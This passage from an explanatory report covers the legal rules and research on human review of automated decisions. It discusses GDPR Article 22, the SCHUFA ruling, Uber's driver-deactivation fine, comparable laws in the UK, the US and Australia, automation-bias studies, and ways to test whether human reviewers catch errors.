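An agency can argue that it hasn't decided anything yet if a flag leads only to a closer look at a file, but not if the flag stops a payment.

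Article 22 applies only to decisions that are solely automated. If an officer weighs the evidence and makes up her own mind, the article doesn't apply, however much the software contributed. A recipient whose file got ten minutes of an officer's honest attention therefore has no rights under Article 22, even if the officer was wrong. If the officer merely signs, the article probably does apply. According to National Law Review, a nominal review or routine approval is unlikely to be enough to avoid it.

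Losing income, being refused credit and having a job application rejected are standard examples of a significant effect. A benefits agency can't easily argue that a sum is too small to count, because cutting a statutory benefit changes what someone is legally entitled to receive. Even a correction of 20 arguably has a legal effect. The size of the effect matters more when a shop refuses to let a customer pay by invoice.

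An exception applies if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The agency would need a law that authorises the decision. Consent would be a poor basis, because a recipient who would lose her income by refusing hasn't agreed freely.

Under Article 22's contract and consent exceptions, a person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. A benefits recipient, who usually has more to lose, may therefore have less definite safeguards than someone applying for a phone contract.

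The answer to the fourth question also determines when a person gets involved. If no exception applies, software can't make the decision alone, so a person has to make it before it takes effect. If one applies, the organisation can generally act first and provide human intervention when someone asks. Under another article of the GDPR, it has a month to respond to the request, or three if the request is complex. In those three months, a recipient whose payments stopped could miss 2,700.

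### When a score counts as a decision

In automated decisions, one company often calculates a score and another acts on it, so each can say the other made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this arrangement in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held on them and how it had reached their score. SCHUFA provided the score and a general description of its method, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also argued that it hadn't decided anything, since the lender had refused the loan.

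According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the applicant's score is too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The lender can't explain a score it didn't calculate, and without this ruling SCHUFA, which can, would have no duty to do so under the rules on automated decisions.

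The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company that breaks it can't defend itself by saying that nobody objected.

The judgment doesn't specify how heavy the reliance must be. Suppose the example agency's officers confirm 3,960 of its 4,000 flags. Such a high rate of agreement could mean that the software is good, but 1,200 of the 4,000 flags are wrong, so the officers are evidently following it. If they cleared 900 of the wrongly flagged people, as in the earlier example, the agency could fairly say that its officers make the decisions. Most organisations don't know their true error rate, so they would find the same percentages much harder to interpret.

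Under SCHUFA, a person who successfully challenges her credit score may still not get the loan she applied for. The credit agency can correct the score but can't grant the loan, and nothing in the judgment requires the lender to reopen her application. By the time the agency corrects the score, someone else may have bought the flat she wanted.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

The largest GDPR penalty so far for automated decisions went to Uber. Its software tracked drivers' behavior and passenger ratings, and deactivated a driver's account when it detected possible fraud or a rating that was too low.

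In 2020, a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch Data Protection Authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. On 21 August 2026, it announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for deactivations between 2018 and 2022.

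CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case throughout, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) summarises the finding as a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". It covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent ones for low ratings. The decisions were significant because drivers with blocked accounts couldn't take rides or earn money through Uber. The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions, which IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) identifies as a breach of Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR.

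PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The timing matters because Uber paused the driver's income when nobody had examined the accusation against him. A hold would have delayed the deactivation until someone had done so.

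A driver might have answered some of the accusations in a sentence. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber's systems looked for drivers who took unnecessary detours to raise the fare, or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. A driver may take a detour because the police have closed a road or his passenger wants to stop at a pharmacy. Suppose he earns €120 a day, and Uber suspends him for five days over a detour that added €9 to a fare. He loses €600 even if Uber later clears him. Uber could instead have withheld the disputed €9 while it asked him what had happened.

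An immediate suspension would be easier to defend if a passenger had reported an assault, as it is for the bus driver who may be having seizures. Suspected overcharging is rarely that urgent.

Uber disputes much of this. Reuters reports that the company says its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a decision to deactivate a driver permanently. The Dutch authority says software sometimes did permanently deactivate drivers with low ratings. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement without evidence about who looked at those cases and what they did.

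Even if Uber is right about the permanent deactivations, it still has to defend the temporary ones. Their brevity might show that their effect wasn't significant, but not that a person took part in them. Even the argument about effect would be weak in the case of a driver who needed that week's earnings to pay his rent.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That count covers one year out of several and leaves out everyone Uber suspended for suspected fraud, so dividing the fine by it gives a misleading figure of about €6.5 million per driver. According to PPC Land, the authority hasn't published its own count.

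The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is about 1.85% of that, and the legal maximum is 4%. A penalty based on turnover is meant to deter a large company, so it needn't match what the drivers lost. But the number of people harmed should affect how serious a breach is, and Uber's objection would have some force if that number turned out to be small.

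Uber has appealed the fine, as Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) confirmed in November. The fine may yet be annulled or changed. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis in which close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or were under challenge.

Even if the fine stands, the drivers will receive none of it. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them get their data, told Reuters that it is preparing a class action for compensation. The authority says that Uber has since stopped the practice, but a driver who lost his income in 2018 has waited eight years for a ruling that can still be appealed.

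Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* describes the case of Brahim Ben Ali, a driver from near Lille. He says that Uber disconnected him without explanation after he helped organise protests in 2019, and that it refused or only partly answered his requests for his data. He believed that an algorithm had removed him. He may have been right, but if a manager had made the decision, Article 22 wouldn't have applied. He would first have had to find out which it was, and only Uber could easily establish that.

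### Has Article 22 changed?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land, the proposal would have replaced the individual right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have made clear that an organisation may decide by software alone even if a person could have made the decision.

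The proposed wording would mostly affect the contract exception. At present, a company has trouble arguing that automation is "necessary" for a contract if its staff could do the same work. Under the new wording, Uber could have argued more easily that it needed automatic suspensions to carry out its contracts with drivers, but it would still have had to provide safeguards.

These changes have not passed, so the existing Article 22 remains in force. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a draft compromise among the member states that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. The summary in Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* covers many amendments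 to the GDPR but doesn't mention Article 22, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Council left the article alone. The European Parliament still has to adopt its own position before it and the Council can negotiate a final text.

### The British approach

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules that took effect in February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

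The EU prohibits significant automated decisions unless one of three exceptions applies. The UK now generally allows them as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. A British agency that pays disability benefits would therefore have less freedom to automate its decisions than one that only compares wage records.

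The law firm Mills & Reeve says that a British company can now rely on its "legitimate interests" to justify automated decisions. It adds that Uber's process still might not have been legal in the UK, because a company must also provide information and a route to human review.

But the British rule lets the review come after the decision takes effect. A platform could use software to suspend a driver on Monday, tell him why, and have a person review the case on Thursday if he asks. Under the EU's rule, unless an exception applies, a person must review the case before the suspension. The British rule also relies on people to use their rights. PPC Land reports a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five people didn't know they had a right to human intervention. If the same share of the example agency's 1,200 wrongly flagged recipients never asked for a review, about 480 would get no benefit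 from that right.

The British approach has some merit. A strict prohibition can lead an organisation to have a person review every decision just to satisfy the law, which may delay decisions without improving them much. A lender that approves loans automatically and has skilled staff reconsider refusals might serve its customers better. The argument is weaker when a decision takes away someone's existing income, because that person loses money every day the review takes.

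According to Cripps, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, lists recruitment, credit, insurance and access to public services as examples of decisions that can have a significant impact. The ICO also published draft guidance on the new rules for consultation in 2026. The draft can change, and even final guidance doesn't bind a court, so the guidance isn't a settled definition of meaningful involvement.

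### A stronger rule for platform workers

Drivers and couriers in the EU should soon have more protection than Article 22 gives them. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive's rules on automated management protect people who work through digital platforms, whether they are employees or self-employed.

Under the directive, a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The contract and consent exceptions in Article 22 don't remove this requirement. The rule covers suspensions of any length, so Uber's argument that its suspensions were brief wouldn't exempt them. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

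Unlike most of these laws, the directive also covers undoing a decision. If a decision has infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that isn't possible, offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future and, if necessary, change the software or stop using it.

Even so, the directive doesn't require the platform to keep the account open during the review. Suppose a manager spends two minutes on a fraud report, suspends a driver and clears him two weeks later. A person made the decision and the platform met its deadline, but the driver lost two weeks of income from the platform.

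How well the directive works will depend on national legislation. IO+ reported in August that member states were still putting it into law. If a country misses the deadline, a driver there normally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and would have to rely on the GDPR and existing employment law in the meantime.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mainly a duty to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, although it is often cited as a right to human oversight. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, decide not to use the system, and stop it. Another article requires organisations using such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

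These duties will apply even if a person formally makes the final decision, so they can cover cases that Article 22 doesn't. They start to apply on 2 December 2027, along with the Act's other duties for listed high-risk uses.

Article 14 gives the affected person no rights. Even if the example agency bought software with a good override function and authorized its officers to use it, a wrongly flagged recipient would have no right under this article to make them consider her case. She would need to rely on the GDPR or ordinary benefits law for that.

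"Reverse" in Article 14 also refers only to the system's output, such as a flag, not to the recipient's missed payments or lost flat.

### California, Colorado and Australia

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22 of the GDPR. The Constitution requires a government agency that takes away someone's benefits to provide due process, and courts decide what process is due by balancing the interests set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Private companies don't have that duty, so people who deal with them must rely on laws for particular fields and on state law.

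California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027 if they use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, education, health care and work, including the suspension or termination of workers. The rules apply to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law, such as those with large revenues. They don't apply to public agencies, including the example agency.

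A business must tell people before it uses the technology and usually let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The business therefore chooses whether people get a safeguard before the decision or after it. A worker can't insist on an opt-out, even if she would much rather keep her job during a review than win it back later.

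The rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the technology's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This test is more useful than asking whether a human was "in the loop" because it specifies what the human must do.

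Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, postponed it, and in 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers important decisions in fields such as employment, housing, lending and health care. A person can correct wrong data and ask for human review, but only after an adverse decision.

Australia's new duty is much weaker. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs that make, or substantially and directly help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. They must list the kinds of information used and the kinds of decision involved. The duty doesn't include a right to human review or a new way to contest a decision.

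This would have done little about Robodebt. The department could have complied by adding a paragraph to its privacy policy about using tax records to identify overpayments. A journalist or campaign group might have noticed it and asked questions sooner, but a student with a false debt of A$2,600 would still have had to find her old payslips.

The table compares the main rules. "Before" means that a person must examine the case before an adverse decision takes effect.

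| Law, and who is covered | Review before or after effect | Right to contest | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR Article 22:** people in the EU facing significant decisions made solely by software | Before, unless an exception applies | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions; otherwise it depends on the authorising law | 25 May 2018 |
| **UK Data (Use and Access) Act:** people facing similar decisions in the UK | After is usually enough | Yes | 5 February 2026 |
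| **EU Platform Work Directive:** people working through digital platforms | Before, for account suspensions and closures; again after, on request | Yes, with a reply within two weeks | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| **AI Act Article 14:** people affected by high-risk AI, but only indirectly | No fixed time; an overseer must be able to override the system | No | 2 December 2027 for listed uses |
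| **California's privacy rules:** people dealing with covered businesses | An opt-out before, or an appeal after if the business offers one instead | Only if the business offers the appeal | 1 January 2027 |
| **Colorado's 2026 law:** people facing important decisions in listed fields | After | Yes, by correcting data and asking for review | 1 January 2027 |
| **Australia's Privacy Act:** people whose data covered organisations use in such decisions | None | No new right | 10 December 2026 |

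### The missing duty to undo the effects

Most of the laws in the table would help the woman in the earlier example, who lost her flat before the agency corrected its mistake, to get a different decision. They provide much less help with the loss of the flat or the expensive loan she took out in the meantime.

The GDPR gives her a right to have inaccurate data corrected and a right to compensation for damage caused by an infringement. But if a law authorised the automated decision and the agency provided the required safeguards, the agency could make an honest mistake and correct it on request without infringing the GDPR. In that case it would owe her no compensation under the GDPR. Her right to the arrears would come from benefits law. The Platform Work Directive has clearer duties to correct and compensate, but she isn't a platform worker, and those duties also depend on an infringement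 of the worker's rights.

None of the seven provisions generally requires an organisation to keep paying someone while it reviews her case, though other laws sometimes do. In some countries, appealing a public authority's adverse decision automatically suspends it until someone rules on the appeal, which may help a benefits recipient more than anything in Article 22.

Without such a rule, an agency that complied with Article 22 could do great harm. If a law authorised its decisions and required only human intervention on request, and each request took the full three months, the agency could withhold as much money from wrongly flagged recipients as in the earlier example with no hold.

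## Making human review more than a formality

A recipient who asks for human intervention gains nothing if the reviewer confirms whatever the software concluded. Suppose the example agency goes further than many laws require and has officers review all 4,000 flags before it stops any payments. The officers catch half of the 1,200 wrong flags and mistakenly clear 5% of the 2,800 right ones, so they change 600 + 140 = 740 decisions, or 18.5% of the total.

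A manager could present that figure as proof that the officers think for themselves, but 600 people who owe nothing still lose their payments. They may also find it harder to get anyone to listen because an officer has nominally checked their cases.

### What a reviewer needs

To catch a mistake, an officer needs the evidence, enough time and training to assess it, and the authority to act on her conclusion. She also has to be able to disagree with the software without suffering for it, and she shouldn't be reviewing her own decision. An agency's records often reveal which of these is missing:

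| What the reviewer needs | What the records look like without it |
|---|---|
| The evidence as well as the score | She closes cases without opening the wage records, and her notes repeat the software's wording |
| Time | Reviews get shorter as the queue grows, and she changes fewer decisions on busy days |
| Training | Officers who get the same file reach different conclusions, or all miss the same kind of mistake |
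| Authority | She marks a flag as wrong, but the payment stops anyway or the case waits for a manager |
| No penalty for disagreeing | She changes far fewer decisions after a performance review, or clearing a flag takes much longer than confirming it |
| Independence from the first decision | The same name appears on both decisions, or officers change their own team's decisions less often than another team's |

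An officer who sees only a risk score of 0.83 has no reason to clear the woman with the disputed sum of 450. If the screen also shows that she declared the same 450 in January, the officer may resolve the case in a minute.

Even a badly designed form can penalize officers for disagreeing with the software. Suppose confirming a flag takes one click, but clearing it requires a written justification that takes 25 minutes. An officer who clears three flags a day spends 75 minutes on justifications, in which she could have reviewed nearly two more files. If her target is nine files a day, she will soon notice that confirming flags makes it easier to meet. Nevada's plan to investigate every disagreement between a referee and the software could also have discouraged referees from disagreeing. An agency could instead ask for a short reason whether the officer confirms or clears a flag.

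None of these signs is conclusive. An officer may close a file in two minutes because the recipient has written to admit the overpayment. The agency should compare similar files and ask the officers what makes it hard to review cases properly.

### Employers who believed a person was deciding

Some organisations don't realise that their human reviewers aren't really reviewing decisions. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about software that screens job applicants. Its report *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many of these employers were probably making decisions using software alone.

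The chapter *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers thought their software only supported hiring managers' decisions. In one case study, the software scores each applicant red, amber or green, and the manager can read the applicant's answers. He was trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

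The manager therefore gives the most attention to applicants the software already favours. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and he spends four minutes on each of 150 green applicants, one minute on each of 250 amber ones and five seconds on each of 600 red ones. He works 15 hours in total, an average of 54 seconds per applicant, and an employer who looked only at that average would not know that most applicants got five seconds.

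The employer is also unlikely to learn when it has wrongly rejected someone. A manager will notice if a green applicant turns out to be bad at the job, but nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. One employer in the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* chapter did not track how often a reviewer offered a job to someone with a red score. Counting these offers would be an easy first step. If none of 600 red applicants received an offer, the employer could have someone read 50 of their applications without seeing the scores.

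These findings came from voluntary conversations, not an audit, so they can't show how common the problem is. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than other employers. Many of them tested their software for bias, and some reviewed the results monthly. The regulator also wrote to 16 organisations it believed were automating recruitment decisions, and they have since committed to improving, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*.

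### Over-reliance and selective reliance

The hiring manager might be short of time. But even reviewers with plenty of time can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, report that decades of research have found it in experts as much as novices, despite rigorous training. The bias also seems to get worse as the machine improves.

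A different problem is selective reliance, in which people accept the machine's output when it fits what they already believe and question it when it doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who examined how public-sector decision-makers use algorithmic advice, call this "selective adherence". Zerilli and his co-authors call it the "just like I thought" phenomenon and found some evidence of it among officials.

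Selective reliance may not show up in the overall figures at all. Suppose 600 of the agency's 1,200 wrong flags concern recipients under 30, and the officers believe that young people often conceal earnings. The officers catch only 20% of the wrong flags about young recipients (120) but 80% of the others (480). They still catch 600 in total and change 740 decisions, but 480 of the 600 people who wrongly lose their payments are under 30.

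The remedies differ too. A general warning that the software makes mistakes might help an officer who trusts it too much. But an officer who relies on it selectively already knows this, and the warning may just give her another reason to dismiss the flags she dislikes.

### Professionals who had a biased adviser

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay.

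The researchers then trained models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The "fair" models ignored both.

In one study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended partly on how well an applicant they chose had performed. 460 of them decided alone, 474 saw ratings from a fair model, and 477 saw ratings from a generic model. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

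The professionals were no more likely to follow a fair model than a discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model.

Yet the models still affected who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with a fair model and turned into discrimination against women with a generic one. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair ones did not reduce bias about nationality. The researchers describe the professionals as averse to algorithms rather than prone to automation bias, so a reviewer can evidently be reluctant to take a model's advice and still be influenced by its bias.

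The researchers also conclude that participants followed the generic models more often when the models shared their preferences. This may not be evidence of selective reliance. Someone who prefers men will often agree with a model that favours men, even if she never looks at its ratings. Her reliance would be selective only if the ratings influenced her more than they influenced other people. The data don't suggest this, because participants' own preferences affected their choices about equally with and without a model.

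Choosing a stranger to add up numbers is very different from hiring a colleague, so the percentages may not apply to real offices. The follow-up interviews with 13 participants may be more informative. The participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, asked for guidance on when to override the software, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

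### Does a warning about bias help?

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a more specific warning. In their study, 48 non-expert Americans decided whether to grant parole in simulated cases. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The order of the conditions varied. The researchers made up the recommendations so that half were right and half wrong.

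Participants agreed with the recommendations 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would have agreed about 50% of the time if they had ignored the recommendations, so even worthless advice influenced them somewhat. Their accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions.

The researchers' main finding is that the chart made people fairer. They measured fairness by how much each participant's accuracy differed between black and white parole candidates. The average gap was 27 percentage points when participants decided alone, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with both recommendations and the chart.

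But the number of decisions may explain this improvement. If an unbiased participant who is right 60% of the time judges four black and four white candidates, luck alone will produce an average gap of about 27 points, because each decision changes a group's score by 25. With eight of each, the expected gap is about 19 points, and with 16 of each it is about 14. The actual gaps shrank in much the same way. The researchers say that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. Still, a study with equal numbers of decisions would be needed to show that the chart had an effect.

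Zerilli and colleagues discuss other remedies. Some evidence from simulated trials suggests that warning judges about a tool's low accuracy can counteract automation bias. Another remedy is "cognitive forcing", which means designing the system so that people have to pay attention. For example, the agency could require an officer to record her own conclusion from the wage records before she sees the software's. People tend to dislike such systems, and an officer with nine files to finish may enter any answer just to reach the next screen.

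Making officers accountable for their decisions also seems to help, but the effect depends on what the agency holds them accountable for. If managers ask about every missed overpayment and never about a wrongly stopped payment, an officer protects herself by confirming every flag.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks governments have relied on human oversight without good evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, others rely on an official's discretion, and a few call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people generally can't provide the protection these policies promise.

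Part of his evidence comes from experiments on risk scores he ran with Yiling Chen. Participants were poor at judging how accurate the predictions were, and when they departed from the predictions, they usually did so in the wrong cases. They also showed racial bias in how they used the predictions. Green and Chen later found that a risk score can make people give more weight to risk than to other considerations. An officer at the example agency who sees a score of 0.83 might think harder about whether the recipient was overpaid and less about whether she can afford to lose the money. Even an accurate score could influence the decision in this way.

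Green finds similar problems outside the laboratory. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants whose scores supported release. He notes exceptions, such as staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of a child-welfare tool's errors.

His second criticism is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. The supreme courts of Wisconsin and Indiana allowed risk scores in sentencing because judges could decide how much weight to give them. If judges can't reliably tell when a score is wrong, their discretion doesn't justify using it. Oversight policies also shift blame from the people who bought and designed the system to the official who used it.

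Suppose the example agency has two reviewers, who each check 2,000 flags and approve 300 wrong ones. If a newspaper reports on the stopped payments, their managers can truthfully say that a reviewer approved every one. But the managers chose software whose flags are wrong 30% of the time, and they set the reviewers' workload. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule".

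Green would make the institution responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's justification. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) likewise recommends using human overseers only where they have proved effective for the case in question.

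### Replies to Green

Human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions drivers who took over from autonomous cars in danger, British child-welfare experts who corrected bad advice, and the many ChatGPT users who have spotted factual errors. In the article's own experiment, however, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The drivers and experts may have done better because they could check the machine against something they saw or knew. An officer would need the payslip, not just the score, to make a similar check.

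Imperfect review can also be well worth its cost. The officers who catch 600 wrong flags save recipients 1.62 million, using the earlier figure of 2,700 for each wrongly stopped payment. Their 4,000 reviews cost the agency 160,000, at 40 each including overheads, and it loses another 84,000 on the 140 overpayments they miss, at 600 each. Green could accept all this and still object if the agency used these officers to justify software that it shouldn't have bought. His argument gives much stronger reason to distrust assurances about human review than to abolish it.

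Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, defend human oversight more broadly, identifying three ways it could make AI fairer: people can correct errors and bias, be held responsible, and bring empathy to a decision. They acknowledge that overseers may lack time or knowledge, or trust the system too much, but still consider the extra safeguard preferable from a regulator's point of view.

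The experiments cast doubt on the first claim, and the second is hard to reconcile with Green's point about blame. A legal system can hold an officer responsible for 300 mistakes, but this is fair only if she had a reasonable chance of preventing them. Holding her responsible would also do little to deter the managers who could have fixed the software.

Empathy is a better reason for human review, and experiments that score people on accuracy can't measure it. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that he has been caring for his siblings. An officer might similarly learn that a recipient is about to be evicted, and postpone a deduction that the rules allow. To do this, the officer needs to talk to the recipient, not just read a file, and needs the power to postpone the deduction.

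Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly supports these aims. Among other gaps, it lacks provisions on oversight by the organisation as a whole and on how long oversight should last. They therefore share Green's concern that the law requires too little of institutions, though they are more hopeful than he is about individual overseers.

Zerilli and colleagues take a more radical view. They would bar people from interfering with software's output on tasks where it clearly outperforms them, because interference can make the results worse. This is sensible for calculating a deduction once the facts are settled, but it would be a mistake for deciding whether the 450 was January's pay, because the recipient may have told the officer something the software doesn't know. An agency therefore has to divide the work into parts before deciding where human judgment belongs.

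### Planting test cases

An agency can't easily produce the evidence Green demands, because it doesn't know which of its real flags are wrong. The share of decisions that officers change is not enough evidence. If officers cleared 18.5% of the flags at random, they would also change 740 decisions, but they would clear only 222 of the 1,200 wrong flags, along with 518 of the right ones.

The agency can test how well its officers judge flags by planting cases whose answers it already knows. It takes old files in which later evidence settled the matter, changes the names and other identifying details, and puts them in the queue as if they were new flags. Half of these flags should be right and half wrong, because if all were wrong, an officer who cleared every case would get a perfect score. Officers should know that the agency does this, but not which files are tests. The system has to block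 any letter or payment change that a test decision would normally trigger.

Suppose the agency plants 100 wrong flags and 100 right ones over a year, and the officers clear 50 of the first group and 5 of the second. If w is the share of real flags that are wrong, the share of real decisions they change should be:

0.50 × w + 0.05 × (1 − w) = 0.185

This gives w = 0.135 ÷ 0.45 = 0.30, so the agency can infer that about 1,200 of its 4,000 flags are wrong and that its officers miss about 600 of those. At the same 40 per review, the 200 tests cost 8,000.

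The estimate is rough. Catching 50 of the 100 wrong flags in the test is consistent with a true catch rate of about 40% to 60%, so between about 390 and 930 errors could be getting through. That is precise enough to show that the agency has a serious problem, but not to rank its officers, since an officer who misses six of her ten test cases may just have been unlucky.

Easy test cases would make the officers look better at catching mistakes than they are. If the planted mistakes were so obvious that officers caught 80% of them, the agency would estimate by the same calculation that only 720 flags are wrong and 144 errors get through. The agency should include difficult files in the test and check its estimate by thoroughly investigating a small random sample of real flags.

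With a few variations, the tests can also help explain why officers miss mistakes. The agency could remove the software's score and conclusion from half of the test files. If officers catch 75% of the wrong flags in those files and 50% in the rest, seeing the software's output is causing them to miss mistakes. If they catch 50% in both, they probably need better evidence or training. The agency could also check for selective reliance by giving different officers the same file with only the recipient's age changed.

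Test cases work only where there is a right answer. There is one for whether an employer paid the 450 for work in January, but experienced officers may reasonably disagree about whether a debt would cause too much hardship. High scores on wage records would therefore not prove that officers handle hardship well. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises a similar difficulty for fairness in hiring. European discrimination law depends heavily on context and judges' intuition, so it is often unclear what an unbiased decision would have been, and therefore whether the machine improperly influenced the reviewer.

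Someone other than the reviewers should be responsible for the results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes a hiring manager who assesses individual applicants from a technician who monitors the whole system and a compliance officer who assesses possible unfairness. At the example agency, the person who monitors the system might notice that every officer misses late wages, a pattern no officer could see in her own files, and have January's declaration added to the screen.

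The officers should get their results too. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. An officer who learns that she missed seven cases of late wages knows what to look for next time. If the agency uses the results mainly to discipline people, officers may try to work out which cases are tests instead of looking for mistakes.

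An agency can run the same tests before it starts using new software, which would provide some of the evidence Green wants. If officers still miss half of the wrong flags after their screens, training and workload have improved, the agency should improve the flags themselves or stop using them to take people's money.

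## Checking whether wrong decisions get corrected

If the example agency keeps its current software and review process, it will stop or reduce payments in 3,260 of the 4,000 flagged cases each year. It will be right in 2,660 of these cases and wrong in 600, an error rate of 18%, and the 600 people wrongly affected will depend on appeals to correct the decisions.

Suppose 10% of the wrongly treated people appeal, compared with 1% of the others, and the appeals officers always reach the right answer. The agency then receives about 87 appeals, 60 of them from people who were wrongly treated, so about 69% succeed. But the error rate is 18%, and 540 wrongly treated people never get their money. The appeal success rate could therefore mislead a journalist into thinking that most of the agency's decisions are wrong, or a manager into thinking that the agency corrects its mistakes.

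### Following cases through the records

The agency has to follow wrong decisions from the first letter to the last payment to see whether they get corrected. It can start with who appeals. Suppose 100 of the 600 wrongly treated people live near a free advice centre, and 30 of them appeal, while only 30 of the other 500 do. If all the appeals succeed, 30% of the people near the centre get their mistakes corrected on appeal, compared with 6% of everyone else, even though the appeals officers treat every appeal alike.

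Agencies can understate waiting times because they often measure only the appeals they have finished. Suppose the agency closed 57 of the 87 appeals after an average of 30 days, and the other 30 have been open for 120 days. It could truthfully publish an average of 30 days for closed appeals, but the average wait across all 87 is already 61 days.

Winning an appeal also doesn't guarantee prompt payment. If the appeals office has to email the payments office about each successful case, some emails will be missed. Suppose 45 of the 60 winners get their arrears within two weeks and the other 15 have to chase them. The agency has then promptly corrected 45 of its 600 mistakes, or 7.5%.

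Finally, the records should show whether a successful appeal led anyone to look for other people with the same problem, such as late wages.

### What a high reversal rate can mean

The reversal rate depends on how many decisions are wrong and on who appeals. If appeals officers always decide correctly, the relationship is simple:

odds that an appeal succeeds = k × odds that a decision is wrong

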